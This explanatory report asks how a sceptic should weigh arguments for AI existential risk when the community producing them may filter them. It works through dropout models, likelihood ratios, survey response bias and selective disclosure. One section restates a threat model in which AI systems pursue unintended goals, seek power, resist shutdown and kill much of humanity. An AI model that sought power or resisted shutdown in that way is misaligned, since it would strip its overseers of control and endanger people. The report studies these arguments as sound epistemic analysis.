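# Can a sceptic learn from AI arguments while distrusting how they were selected?

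## What exactly does the sceptic distrust?

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that advanced AI systems wipe out humanity or permanently end human control over the future. Organised work on this risk began in the early 2000s, when a few philosophers and programmers started writing about machines more capable than people. University researchers, forecasting groups, charities and safety teams inside AI companies now work on it, and many of these people know one another and read the same forums. Some critics reject their arguments on the merits. Others object to how the arguments are produced and how they reach readers. This objection raises a question in the theory of evidence about what anyone can learn from an argument that a community may have found, refined and passed on because of its conclusion.

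A sceptic might know some statistics but no machine learning. A friend sends her a careful essay arguing that AI could kill a large part of humanity this century. She looks for a mistake and cannot find one. She still does not believe the conclusion, because the essay, the rebuttals to its critics and the forum that published both come from one circle of people, most of whom were worried about AI before they began writing about it. She suspects that such a circle could produce an essay she cannot fault whether or not its conclusion is true.

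The forecaster Nuño Sempere holds this view. In *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence* (2023), he explained why estimates such as an 80% chance of doom by 2070 made him uneasy. He pointed to selection effects, which make us more likely to encounter some arguments or people than others for reasons other than truth, as well as to unhealthy habits of thought in the community and long chains of reasoning built on imperfect concepts. The last reason is an object-level argument, meaning one about the question itself, and it would apply no matter who had made the case. The other two concern the people and the process. Sempere still called the risk important and put his own probability of doom at around 10%.

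### The claim, and the usual case for it

Writers on AI risk often argue past each other because they have different disasters in mind. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) found that people on both sides used "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" interchangeably, and they propose reserving "existential" for extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, a 2023 project with eleven sceptics and eleven worried participants, used a wider definition that included very low self-reported well-being. From here on, this report considers the narrower and easier-to-follow claim that AI causes a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2100.

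Forecasters have estimated the probability of nearly this claim. In a 2022 tournament, Hadshar reports, the median superforecaster (someone with a record of accurate short-range predictions) gave a 2.13% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within some five-year period before 2100. The median expert gave 12%. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, the median expert gave 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid, so neither figure is an overall estimate. None of these numbers is a measurement. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* illustrates this with an 80% forecast that aliens will land within ten years, which nobody would accept without asking for the evidence behind it.

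What is the evidence behind the AI figures? Much of it is a chain of argument. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, split the chain into premises, and *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) restated them as short claims. With the last step fitted to the death of a tenth of humanity, the case runs like this:

1. Before 2100, developers build AI systems that plan and act at least as well as skilled people, and find it worthwhile to deploy them.
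2. Some of these systems pursue goals that their developers did not intend, because it is hard to specify exactly what one wants or to train it in.
3. Those systems seek power and resist shutdown, since resources and continued operation help with almost any goal. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence.
4. People fail to stop them in time.
5. The struggle, or whatever the systems do after winning it, kills at least a tenth of humanity.

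A reader can accept any four of these and doubt the fifth. Some forecasters in the 2022 tournament doubted that sufficiently advanced AI would arrive in time. Others expected AI to help with safety research, or thought that governments and firms would never hand over critical systems. In the 2026 survey, some respondents expected smaller disasters to trigger protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne question the last step. They argue that states seek power without obliterating every rival, partly because they may care a little about the people in rival states, and that AI systems might do the same. This is a stronger objection to extinction than to the claim here, since a fight for control could kill hundreds of millions of people without anyone intending it.

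Carlsmith gave each premise a probability. He put 65% on advanced systems becoming feasible by 2070, 80% on strong incentives to deploy them, 40% on safe versions being much harder to build than unsafe but attractive ones, and 65% on some deployed systems then seeking power in ways that do damage on the order of a trillion dollars. Each figure assumes that the earlier premises hold, so multiplying them gives the probability of all four, about 14%. The remaining steps brought him down to roughly 5% for existential catastrophe, and when he tried low and high values for the premises, the answer ranged from about 1% to 40%. Multiplying in this way can also give too low an estimate, if it models only one of several routes to the same outcome. In AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, any one of several routes is enough to lead from badly motivated systems to human loss of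 control.

Misuse could also cause the same death toll without steps 2 and 3. Swoboda and colleagues treat it as a separate pathway, in which AI helps a small group make a lethal pathogen. The AI would not need goals of its own.

The reader with the essay may have no objection to any particular step, but she does not know how strongly her failure to find a fault supports the argument.

### Three things to distrust

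She might distrust the stock of arguments. If many able people spend years looking for reasons to worry, and few spend as long looking for reasons not to, the reasons to worry will be more numerous and better defended, even where good replies exist that nobody has worked out. There is some evidence of this imbalance. Swoboda and colleagues note that the case for existential risk has had book-length and academic treatment, while the criticism has appeared mostly in interviews, opinion pieces and social media posts. One of the seven works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, so the observation does not come only from the sceptical side. We can't infer from it which side would have the stronger case if both had put in the same work. Defenders of the case also dispute which side has the advantage, because machine learning researchers far outnumber the people who work on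 catastrophic risk and have had strong motives to publish a rebuttal.

Or she might distrust who ends up studying the arguments. Philip Trammell's *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?* describes people hearing a case in rounds, where only those who find the first round persuasive stay for the second. After a few rounds, most of the people who know the deeper arguments believe the conclusion, even if most of a random sample of the public would reject it after hearing every round. So "nearly everyone who has studied this is worried" may be accurate and still give little evidence about the risk.

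The sceptic may also distrust the individual speaker, who may leave things out. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, gave the standard illustration in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (2007). A salesman wants you to buy a closed box that may contain a diamond. The law forbids him to say anything untrue but doesn't require him to tell you all he knows. He points out that the box has a blue stamp, which is more common on boxes with diamonds than on empty ones. Each of his statements is good information, but the list as a whole may mislead you because he stops talking wherever it suits him.

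All of this can happen without anyone lying, and checking facts will not fix it. A lopsided stock of arguments makes any comparison of the published cases for and against unreliable, and self-selected membership makes counts of informed opinion unreliable. But an omission by one speaker distorts only that speaker's account, and a second speaker with different interests can often supply what was left out.

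That possibility of repair distinguishes doubt about one source from global distrust, meaning distrust of everything a community says on a subject. If our reader thinks that one forecaster exaggerates, she can compare his figure with other people's and carry on. But if she thinks that the whole community selects what it publishes in the same way, the other figures are suspect for the same reason, and ten papers that agree may give her hardly more evidence than one. Global distrust is also much harder to establish. Catching one author in an omission does not show that his colleagues share the fault, and some of what the community publishes, such as the results of experiments that outsiders can repeat, depends very little on who was keen to run them.

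### What an argument is worth in numbers

The sceptic can use probability theory to work out how far an argument should move her. Her prior is the probability she gives the claim before hearing the argument, and her posterior is the probability she gives it afterwards. The calculation is easiest in odds, the ratio of the probability that the claim is true to the probability that it is false. A prior of 2%, close to the median superforecaster's figure, is odds of 1 to 49.

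She then asks how probable the evidence is if the claim is true, and how probable it is if the claim is false. The first number divided by the second is the likelihood ratio, and the rule for using it is short:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

When the sceptic gets an argument from other people, her evidence includes the fact that someone produced a case this good and that it reached her. Suppose, with invented figures, that she would expect to meet a case this good half the time if the claim were true and a tenth of the time if it were false. The likelihood ratio is then 5, which raises her odds from 1:49 to 5:49, or her probability from 2% to about 9%.

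A likelihood ratio of 5 is large in this debate. The tournament's superforecasters and experts gave forecasts of 2.13% and 12% respectively, and a ratio of a little over 6 would move someone from the lower figure to the higher. Participants had months to persuade each other, with prizes for good rationales. *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger, 2023) reports minimal convergence, so neither camp gave the other's arguments a ratio close to 6, whatever ratio those arguments deserved.

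### Three ways to respond

She can take the essay at face value, use the ratio of 5 and move to 9%. That is right if the process that brought her the essay would have brought her an equally good one for the other side if one had existed.

She can ignore the essay, which means giving it a likelihood ratio of exactly 1 and staying at 2%. This is justified only if the community was equally likely to produce the essay whether the claim was true or false. dkl9 (2023) objects in *Clever arguers give weak evidence, not zero* that this is rarely so. Making a convincing case is difficult, and for many false claims a clever advocate with ordinary resources cannot do it. If she finds that advocates can easily convince her of false things, her standards are at fault, and she has a reason to distrust her own reaction as well as the source. Some people decline to be moved by any argument they cannot assess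 for that reason.

Or she can estimate the reporting rule, which determines what the source reports and what it leaves out, and discount the evidence accordingly. Yudkowsky's buyer can also consider what the salesman could have said but didn't. If diamond boxes usually show five signs and the salesman mentions one, his silence about the other four is evidence too. Our reader can apply the same reasoning to the essay. Perhaps a community that has worked full time for twenty years would produce a case this good 90% of the time if the claim were true and 60% of the time if it were false. The ratio then falls from 5 to 1.5, and her posterior is about 3%. Both percentages are guesses, and most of the effort lies in improving them, but they let her say roughly how much she has learned from a source she distrusts.

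On this picture, a sceptic is paralysed if she decides in advance to assign a likelihood ratio of 1 to everything that comes from the community. She then gives no weight to either a loose analogy or a striking experimental result, and her posterior stays at her prior however much evidence accumulates. She can require strong evidence before updating, or end up with a low probability, without being paralysed. Paralysis is a problem because she would hold the same probability even if the claim were true, and a blanket rule against filtered arguments guarantees this.

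The worried side becomes overconfident when it treats selected arguments as if nobody had selected them. Three essays with a face-value likelihood ratio of 5 each have a combined ratio of 125, which raises her probability from 2% to about 72%. With a ratio of 1.5 each, the same essays raise it to a little over 6%. Even that is too high if the essays share an assumption, because multiplying their ratios treats them as independent evidence.

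Discrediting an argument only cancels what the argument added, so it should return the sceptic to her prior of 2%. She would be overconfident if she took the filter's existence as a sign that the claim is false and dropped to a tiny fraction of a percent. She needs a further reason to go below her prior, and sometimes she has one. A post on Econlib recommends asking whether an article sent to persuade you is stronger or weaker than you would have expected. If able and motivated people have worked on a case for twenty years and their best essay is feeble, that counts against the claim. But the sceptic could not fault the essay she read, so it gives her no reason to go below 2%.

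## How can honest people produce a one-sided body of arguments?

The sceptic can suspect the process that brought her the essay without accusing anyone of dishonesty. In *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?*, Trammell assumes that people say what they think and leave a discussion when it no longer seems worth their time. Listeners judge the strength of each round of arguments with random errors that average out to zero. Those who stay explain what still bothers them, and a believer replies with the next round.

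Suppose a case has five steps, and each step convinces 80% of the people who hear it. Accepting one step makes a person neither more nor less likely to accept the next. If 1,000 people start, this happens:

| Step | Hear it | Accept it | Leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 800 | 200 |
| 2 | 800 | 640 | 160 |
| 3 | 640 | 512 | 128 |
| 4 | 512 | 410 | 102 |
| 5 | 410 | 328 | 82 |

Of the 410 people who heard the whole case, 328 (80%) believe it. If we instead paid a random 1,000 people to sit through all five steps, whether or not they liked the early ones, only 328 (33%) would accept every step. People react the same way in both cases, but the 80% figure leaves out the 590 who left before the end.

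The 80% is just the acceptance rate of the last step. If each of the first four steps convinced only half the people who heard it, about 63 out of 1,000 people would reach the fifth step and 50 would accept it. Then 80% of informed people would still believe the claim, although only 5% of a random group would. Someone who knows only the 80% figure can't tell how many people rejected the earlier steps.

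The size of the gap depends on the steps being independent. If the same 800 people liked every step, everyone who heard the whole case would believe it, and so would 80% of a random group. Real audiences probably fall in between, because a person who likes one argument about AI risk will often like the next.

### Why each objection looks wrong

The 672 people who left disagree about which step fails. Whichever step a dropout rejects, 80% of the people who heard it accepted it, so they think the objection is mistaken. The 328 believers accepted all five steps, so they think every objection is mistaken. They can truthfully say that most people who know the arguments agree with them, and that most people who have considered any particular objection reject it. But the case needs all five steps, so a single correct objection defeats it.

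This arithmetic is the same whether the claim is true or false. Each step could convince 80% of hearers because the claim is true and the arguments are good, with the rest misjudging them, or because the claim is false but the arguments are well made. The sceptic can't tell from the pattern which case she is looking at unless she has some idea of how persuasive the steps would be in each.

A bad early step can protect the later ones from criticism, as the Twitter user 1a3orn pointed out in a thread quoted by a commenter in a discussion of *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?* on the forum LessWrong. Suppose the first step convinces only 20% of hearers and the other four still convince 80% each. Then 102 people hear the last step and about 20 of them reject it, compared with 82 before, so the movement has lost three quarters of its best-informed critics. 1a3orn compared this to advance-fee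 fraud, where an implausible opening story drives away everyone who would have caused trouble later. A rude or long-winded author can have the same effect without intending it.

A lecture at Harvard in March 2026 shows how strongly an audience can be selected before it hears any arguments. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed people who came to hear Soares argue that advanced AI threatens human extinction. Before he spoke, their median estimate of the risk was already in the 40–60% range, while AI researchers answering a similar question in 2023 had a median of 5%. Some of that gap may come from two more years of AI progress and from the wording, which told the audience to assume that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. The study reports that the median rose from about 50% before the talk to about 70% after it. About 180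 people attended, but this comparison includes only the 89 who answered both times and leaves out another 40 who answered only beforehand. If some of those 40 left because the talk had failed to convince them, their absence accounts for part of the rise.

One result fits the dropout model less well. Attendees who already knew the arguments well were no more worried before the talk than those who knew little. But all of them had chosen to come, so the sample can't show what happened to people who had lost interest earlier.

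### Where the effort goes

Dropping out also helps explain why the two sides put unequal work into their arguments. People who find the case convincing are more likely to spend their careers on it, while someone who finds it weak usually moves on to other work and leaves the objection half-finished. Funders can add to the imbalance with good motives. A foundation that considers the risk large will pay people to study it, and most applicants will already be worried about it.

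Researchers' choices about what to write down can also make a body of arguments one-sided. Compte (2023), in *Belief formation and the persistence of biased beliefs*, models people who save mental effort by ignoring weak evidence. This works well for most questions, but it fails when the evidence for a theory is strong and rare while the evidence against it is weak and common. The evidence people keep can then favour the theory even if it is false. Compte's example is the belief among some maternity nurses that a full moon brings more births. A busy night under a full moon is more memorable than other busy nights.

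Something similar could happen with observations of AI systems. Suppose, with invented figures, that a researcher watches 100 ordinary sessions, and each has a likelihood ratio of 0.98 for the claim that the system is dangerous, which makes it very slight evidence against the claim. One alarming session has a ratio of 5. All 101 sessions together have a ratio of about 0.66, which is mild evidence of safety. If the researcher writes up only the alarming session, readers see only the evidence of danger, with its ratio of 5. In Compte's model, people who know how the record was compiled are not misled by it, and looking at evidence in large batches probably reduces the bias.

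A recent set of interviews shows selection by job and by personal contact. The non-profit Palisade Research filmed current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic talking about the dangers of very advanced AI. According to Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Palisade admits that the sample is not representative. It approached people through its own contacts, those who agreed were mostly people with something to say, and members of safety teams are over-represented. It has published 12 of the 22 interviews so far. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who puts the chance of extinction at 10% or more, says he would leave if he did not believe his work directly reduced the risk. If other safety researchers think the same way, those who stop believing that their work reduces the risk will tend to leave the teams that interviewers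 visit.

Even leading researchers' answers can vary with where they work. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 people from universities and frontier laboratories. The academics were more sceptical than the laboratory staff that AI progress could become explosive. The laboratory staff may know more about what is coming, or people who expect explosive progress may be keener to work there. The interviews can't distinguish between these explanations.

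People may also keep quiet to avoid disagreeing with colleagues. A junior researcher at a safety organisation who starts to doubt the case may say nothing because they worry about friendships or their next grant, and outsiders may take the silence for agreement. Others adopt the view of someone they respect without checking it, so ten people can hold a view that only one of them worked out. It is hard to say how common either is.

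### Who answers the expert surveys

One way around the dropout problem is to ask researchers who never chose to study AI risk. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has done this four times. In 2023 it wrote to everyone it could reach who had recently published in one of six leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports that 2,778 people took part and that the median respondent gave a 5% chance of human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. But the response rate was only 15%, down from 17% in 2022. Worried researchers may have been more willing to answer, which would reintroduce self-selection.

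The team's background adds to the suspicion. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* covered criticism of the team's ties to effective altruism, a movement in which concern about AI is common. Grace replied that she had written one of the best pieces on the counterarguments, and that her colleagues' beliefs vary more than people think. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which also pay for work on AI risk, funded the survey. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace answers that she has little reason to please funders because money for such surveys is easy to find. She adds that much of the survey's funding went on paying respondents $50 each to make the sample less biased.

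To check for bias, Grace and colleagues looked up public information on 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. Industry researchers were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average, and people in Asia were 84% as likely. Most of these characteristics had no clear relation to forecasts. Women gave less extreme predictions in both directions, but they were only about a tenth of the sample. Respondents who had studied in Asia gave higher risk estimates, so having too few of them would make the overall figure too low.

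This comparison can't show whether unworried people stayed away, because nobody knows what the non-respondents think. The indirect evidence is fairly reassuring. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and 95% of those who started the survey finished it. Respondents who had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also had a median of 5%, so committed worriers did not produce that figure. Still, someone with no interest in AI's future might delete the invitation without knowing that the survey concerned risk. In the 2024 round, 12 people used a link to explain why they were declining, and two of them gave reasons related to their views. Grace lists non-response bias among the survey's real limitations and calls it hard to eliminate.

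In 2023, 58% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance of extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction, but 85% of the people contacted did not respond. If fewer than about 49% of the non-respondents would have given at least 5%, the median for everyone contacted would fall below 5%. A gap of nine percentage points is enough, so the exact median depends heavily on who responded. The finding that many researchers take the risk seriously depends on this much less. Even if only a quarter of the non-respondents would have given 5% or more, the share among everyone contacted would still be about 30%.

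The newest round, AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, has similar problems. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the survey ran in December 2024, that about 10% of those invited replied, and that the median answer to the extinction question rose from 5% to 10%. Researchers may have become more worried, but the lower response rate makes it harder to rule out a change in who answered. Staff at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented because those companies now publish less in the venues where AI Impacts finds people to survey.

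In the 2023 survey, respondents who had thought more about AI risk gave somewhat higher probabilities of extremely bad outcomes. This pattern would appear if people who dismiss the subject early stop thinking about it, as in Trammell's model, but it would also appear if the arguments are good and persuade people who think about them.

### What believers can reply

Believers can point out that a true claim would also have more and better arguments on its side. It would attract able defenders, their arguments would survive checking, and opponents would run out of objections. There are few good essays against the germ theory of disease, and nobody takes that as a sign of bias. A one-sided literature is therefore no reason to think a claim false, but it is only weak support for the claim, because selection could have produced much the same literature even if the claim were false.

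The sceptic would learn more from the reactions of people who had no choice about listening. Suppose each step would convince 95% of hearers if the claim were true and 80% if it were false. If someone who chose to hear all five steps believes the claim, the likelihood ratio is 95 to 80, or about 1.2. If a randomly chosen person believes it after being made to hear all five, the ratio is 77 to 33, or about 2.4. Paid forecasting panels are closer to the second case than forum discussions are, although their members are hardly a random sample.

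Another reply is that poor criticism of a claim is some evidence for it. In the same LessWrong discussion, a commenter called Raemon described holding back for years because clever arguments might have made AI risk seem convincing even if it wasn't real. Reading the critics helped change that, because many of them, including the economist Robin Hanson, seemed to Raemon not to understand or address the main points. Noosphere89, who had shared Trammell's essay there, agreed that bad rebuttals are some evidence for a claim but thought that selection effects keep that evidence weak.

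The dropout figures support Noosphere89's caution. Of the 672 people who reject the case in the first example, 590 never heard the last step. Rebuttals from those 590 will miss points that believers consider central, even if the claim is false. The sceptic can learn more from a poor rebuttal when the critic had the time and motivation to study the whole case. Raemon says that some recent critics address most of the real points and still give no good reason to dismiss the risk. That is better evidence, though Raemon judged their replies after years of finding the case increasingly persuasive.

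Noosphere89 adds that in some fields a few unusually able people see things long before everyone else can follow them. Outsiders can find it hard to tell a small group that is right for this reason from one misled by selection effects.

### The sceptics have filters too

The same test applies to people who say there is little to worry about. Companies that sell AI products have an obvious reason to play down their dangers. Some critics think they have a reason to play them up, because talk of dangerous AI makes the product sound powerful. Smartmania reports that Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind invites viewers of her Palisade interview to be suspicious on this point because an AI laboratory pays her. Commercial secrecy could also hide evidence for either side. Of the 25 researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, 17 expected companies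 or governments increasingly to keep systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use.

People who work in a field can be less worried about it than those who considered joining, because some of the worried ones chose other careers. Suppose 300 of 1,000 students interested in AI think it might cause a catastrophe, and half of those 300 choose another field for that reason. Among the students who remain, the worried share is about 18% instead of 30%, although nobody has changed their mind. Kestin and Soares mention career selection as a possible reason why AI researchers' estimates of the risk might be too low. They add that researchers' knowledge of the technical difficulties could raise those estimates.

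Worried researchers may also keep quiet to protect their reputations. In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked how far people's concerns about future AI risks come from misunderstanding AI research. Of those who answered, 55% chose "almost entirely" or "to a large extent". Respondents may have been thinking of the general public, but a young researcher who hears colleagues dismiss such concerns as misunderstandings has a reason not to mention extinction in a job interview. Worried people may also withhold some of their best arguments, because a convincing explanation of how easily someone could build a dangerous system might help someone build it.

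Sceptical circles can also lose people who disagree with them. A reader unconvinced by one sceptical article will probably not read five more, and those who stay will mostly agree with one another. The sceptic therefore can't correct for a one-sided case by reading only its critics. People who drop out early leave their objections undeveloped, while commercial and professional pressure keeps some warnings private. Neither the published literature nor a count of opinions shows how much is missing from each side, so she can't assume that the gaps cancel out.

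## What should one conclude from evidence that someone chose to show?

The sceptic can't see what is missing from either side, but she can often guess how a source chose what to show her. She should therefore update on the fact that the source reported X, not on X alone. The existence of an argument and someone's decision to send it to her are different pieces of evidence, and they can have very different likelihood ratios.

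Suppose for now that the source never says anything false. It can then report X only when X is true, so the likelihood ratio splits into two parts:

likelihood ratio of the report = face-value ratio × selection factor

The face-value ratio is the likelihood ratio of X itself. The selection factor covers only cases in which X is true. It is how many times more likely the source was to report X if the claim is true than if the claim is false. Someone who updates on X alone assumes a selection factor of 1.

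### One report, three reporting rules

Yudkowsky's *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* describes a coin that lands heads either two thirds or one third of the time, with both equally likely at the start. Someone flips it ten times out of sight and truthfully says that flips 4, 6 and 9 were heads. Each head is twice as probable from the heads-biased coin, so taken at face value, the three heads favour that coin by 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 to 1. Yudkowsky argues that the right conclusion could be almost anything, depending on why the speaker mentioned those flips.

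If the speaker decided in advance to report flips 4, 6 and 9 however they landed, the selection factor is 1 and the ratio stays at 8, so the probability of a heads-biased coin rises from 50% to 89%.

Or perhaps the speaker wants the coin to look heads-biased, and names three heads at random whenever there are at least three. Ten flips contain 120 possible trios, and with either coin the speaker is equally likely to name any of them, so it doesn't matter that the speaker named flips 4, 6 and 9. The listener learns only that the coin came up heads at least three times. That happens 99.7% of the time with the heads-biased coin and 70.1% of the time with the other, a ratio of 1.42, which raises her probability that the coin is heads-biased to 59%.

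If the speaker reports every head, the other seven flips were tails. Each tail is twice as probable from the tails-biased coin, so the seven tails give a factor of 1/128. Multiplying this by the factor of 8 from the heads gives a ratio of 1/16, and the probability that the coin is heads-biased falls to about 6%.

| Speaker's rule | Face-value ratio | Selection factor | Likelihood ratio | Heads-biased |
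|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports flips chosen in advance | 8 | 1 | 8 | 89% |
| Names three heads at random | 8 | 0.18 | 1.42 | 59% |
| Names every head | 8 | 1/128 | 1/16 | 6% |

The speaker who names three heads at random is like an advocate with room for three good points. If the speaker had flipped the coin a hundred times, either coin would almost certainly have produced at least three heads, so the listener would have learned almost nothing.

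Zack Davis derives the 89% and the 6% in *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her*. Davis warns, based on the gap between them, that a listener who is wrong about the reporting rule can end up badly mistaken, though selective reports never mislead a listener who knows the rule. Davis imagines a coin that lands heads 99% of the time. Ten thousand flips will include about a hundred tails, and a speaker who reports only those can convince a trusting listener that the coin nearly always lands tails.

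Suppose she doesn't know the rule, but thinks that the three in the table are equally likely and that a speaker who chooses flips in advance picks them at random. She should work out how probable the report is under each rule and average those probabilities, separately for each coin. The average is 0.364% if the coin is heads-biased and 0.277% if it is tails-biased, a ratio of 1.31, so she should be 57% confident that it is heads-biased. Averaging the three answers in the table would give 51%, which is wrong because the report is also evidence about which rule the speaker followed. Someone who names every head will seldom have exactly three to name, and someone who fixes the flips in advance will seldom find that all three were heads, so after the report she should be 74% confident that the speaker was naming three heads at random.

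She can also use this reasoning too freely. Yudkowsky warns against treating "that argument was filtered" as a reason to ignore anything unwelcome. In the table, the selection factor lowers the ratio because of what the listener infers about the flips she hasn't seen. If she had seen the other seven, she would have nothing left to infer and should count all ten. A sceptic who knows the main arguments against AI risk is partly in that position. When a new argument for the risk leaves out the usual objections, she already knows them, so the omission doesn't add to her list.

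### When the filter makes no difference

*Updating Probabilities*, by Grünwald and Halpern, shows that updating on X alone, ignoring the reporting rule, gives the right answer exactly when the source was equally likely to report X in every possible situation where X is true. The paper also shows that this condition holds rather rarely.

The Monty Hall puzzle fails the condition. A car is behind one of three doors, and you pick door 1. The host knows where the car is and always opens another door that hides a goat. This time he opens door 3. If the car is behind door 2, he had to open door 3. If it is behind door 1, he could have opened either door 2 or door 3, and we assume he chose by tossing a fair coin. You were therefore twice as likely to see door 3 open if the car is behind door 2 as if it is behind door 1, so switching wins two times out of three. But if the host opens a door only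 when your first pick is right, switching always loses.

You don't always need to know the rule exactly. Suppose the host must open a door with a goat, but you don't know how he chooses when he has two. He might always prefer door 3, or always avoid it when he can. The probability that the car is behind door 1 could then be anything from zero to one half, so switching never lowers your chance of winning. *Robust Probability Updating* (2015) proposes update rules for problems of this kind, in which ignoring the reporting mechanism gives a wrong answer but the mechanism isn't fully known. The sceptic can likewise try several plausible reporting rules and check whether her conclusion holds under all of them.

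### An advocate's four best arguments

Unlike coin flips, which have only two outcomes, arguments vary in quality. Gwern Branwen's notes, *Biased information as anti-information* (2012), include a chat log in which someone called nshepperd calculates how quality affects the likelihood ratio. Gwern rates his confidence in the page as "unlikely", but the arithmetic is sound.

Suppose every argument for a claim has a score. If the claim is true, the scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 1.05. If it is false, the mean is 0.95. The standard deviation (the spread) is 0.2 in both cases, which is large enough that many arguments for a false claim score higher than many arguments for a true one. An advocate collects some arguments and shows the best four, which score 1.10, 1.09, 1.08 and 1.07.

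All four scores are above both averages, so they look like support for the claim. With these two bell curves, the face-value ratio of an argument with score x is e raised to the power 2.5(x − 1). The four ratios are 1.28, 1.25, 1.22 and 1.19, and their product is 2.34.

But the advocate showed the best four, so every argument he left out must score 1.07 or less. If the claim is true, an argument falls in that range 54% of the time. If it is false, it does so 73% of the time. Each hidden argument therefore multiplies the ratio by 54/73, or about 0.744. An advocate who collected n arguments has hidden n − 4 of them, which gives:

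likelihood ratio = 2.34 × 0.744^(n − 4)

Statisticians call ranked observations like these order statistics. The full probability of seeing these four scores also includes the number of ways four of the n arguments could be the top four. That number is the same whether the claim is true or false, so it cancels out of the ratio.

| Arguments collected | Likelihood ratio | Posterior from a 2% prior |
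|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.34 | 4.6% |
| 6 | 1.29 | 2.6% |
| 7 | 0.96 | 1.9% |
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.8% |
| 20 | 0.02 | 0.04% |

If the advocate collected six arguments, the four he shows are mild evidence for the claim. If he collected ten, the same four are evidence against it, because ten arguments for a true claim would probably include better ones.

The same four arguments are weaker evidence for a claim when they come from a well-funded community that has searched for twenty years than when they come from a student who wrote an essay over a weekend. Coming from the community, they may even count against the claim. To stop counting against it, each of the four would have to score about 0.05 higher if the community had collected ten arguments, and about 0.3 higher if it had collected a hundred.

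This doesn't mean that arguments from a rich community always count against its claim, since the community will usually find better arguments too. When an advocate collects ten, the best four will on average score about 1.36, 1.25, 1.18 and 1.13 if the claim is true, and a set with those scores has a ratio of about 2.5. If the claim is false, the averages are 0.1 lower, and a set with those scores has a ratio of about 0.4. Before the sceptic reads anything, her expected posterior must equal her prior, so if weak sets of arguments would lower her probability, strong ones must raise it.

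The model's result depends on several assumptions. It assumes that the advocate can recognise his best arguments and wants to use them. In the chat, Gwern asked what happens if people tend to offer bad arguments, and nshepperd agreed that the calculation depends on proud supporters knowing the good ones. An essay for newspaper readers may leave out the strongest technical argument because it needs ten pages of mathematics, so the hidden arguments needn't be worse than those shown. The model also assumes that the advocate collects the same number of arguments whether the claim is true or false, though a true claim might have more of them to find. Finally, it treats the arguments as independent, but several arguments about AI risk may rest on a single assumption about how AI systems acquire goals.

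### Does more searching leave her with less to learn?

*Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) shows that a reader can learn more from evidence selected by a biased researcher than from a random sample. The paper compares a reader who sees random observations with one who sees the same number of observations, selected as the highest from a larger pool. The second reader knows the size of the pool and corrects for the selection. If the noise in the observations follows a bell curve, she learns more than the first reader. An argument therefore does not necessarily become less informative as its advocates search harder.

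In nshepperd's model, a single argument drawn at random has an average score of 1.05 if the claim is true and 0.95 if it is false, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The best of ten averages 1.36 if the claim is true and 1.26 if it is false, so the gap is still 0.1, but the standard deviation falls to about 0.12. The two cases therefore overlap less, and a reader who knows that the advocate tried ten arguments can more easily tell whether the claim is true. With a hundred arguments, the standard deviation of the best one is below 0.09.

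How selection affects the reader depends on the shape of the noise. Under exponential noise, where unusually high scores are more common than on a bell curve, the best score depends more on luck as the pool grows, and selection leaves the reader worse off. Arguments might have this kind of noise if a search occasionally turns up one that is brilliant but wrong. Nobody has measured which shape fits arguments about AI.

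The reader also loses the benefit if she doesn't know how hard the advocate searched. In nshepperd's model, the best of ten arguments for a true claim has about the same average score as the best of thirty for a false one. If she thinks the community tried ten when it tried thirty, she will take a score that came from extra searching as evidence that the claim is true. She has trouble learning from the community's best work because the community's size gives her only a rough idea of how many lines of argument people tried and abandoned, not because of the budget itself.

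### When silence is evidence

The hidden arguments in the best-four calculation count against the claim because the reader assumes that the advocate would have shown anything better. Economists have studied when that assumption is safe. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, describes a seller who may conceal facts about a product but can't misreport them. The buyer assumes that whatever the seller withholds is unfavourable, so the seller does best to disclose everything.

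Suppose products are graded from 1 to 10, with each grade equally common. If no seller disclosed a grade, buyers would assume the average, 5.5, so sellers with grades 6 to 10 would disclose theirs. Buyers would then take silence to mean a grade from 1 to 5, with an average of 3, so sellers with a 4 or a 5 would disclose theirs too. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only sellers with grade 1 have no reason to disclose it.

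Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only a limited number of facts. The seller can then show the most favourable ones, and the buyer concludes that each hidden fact is no better than the worst one shown. This is the same inference as the one about the arguments scoring 1.07 or less.

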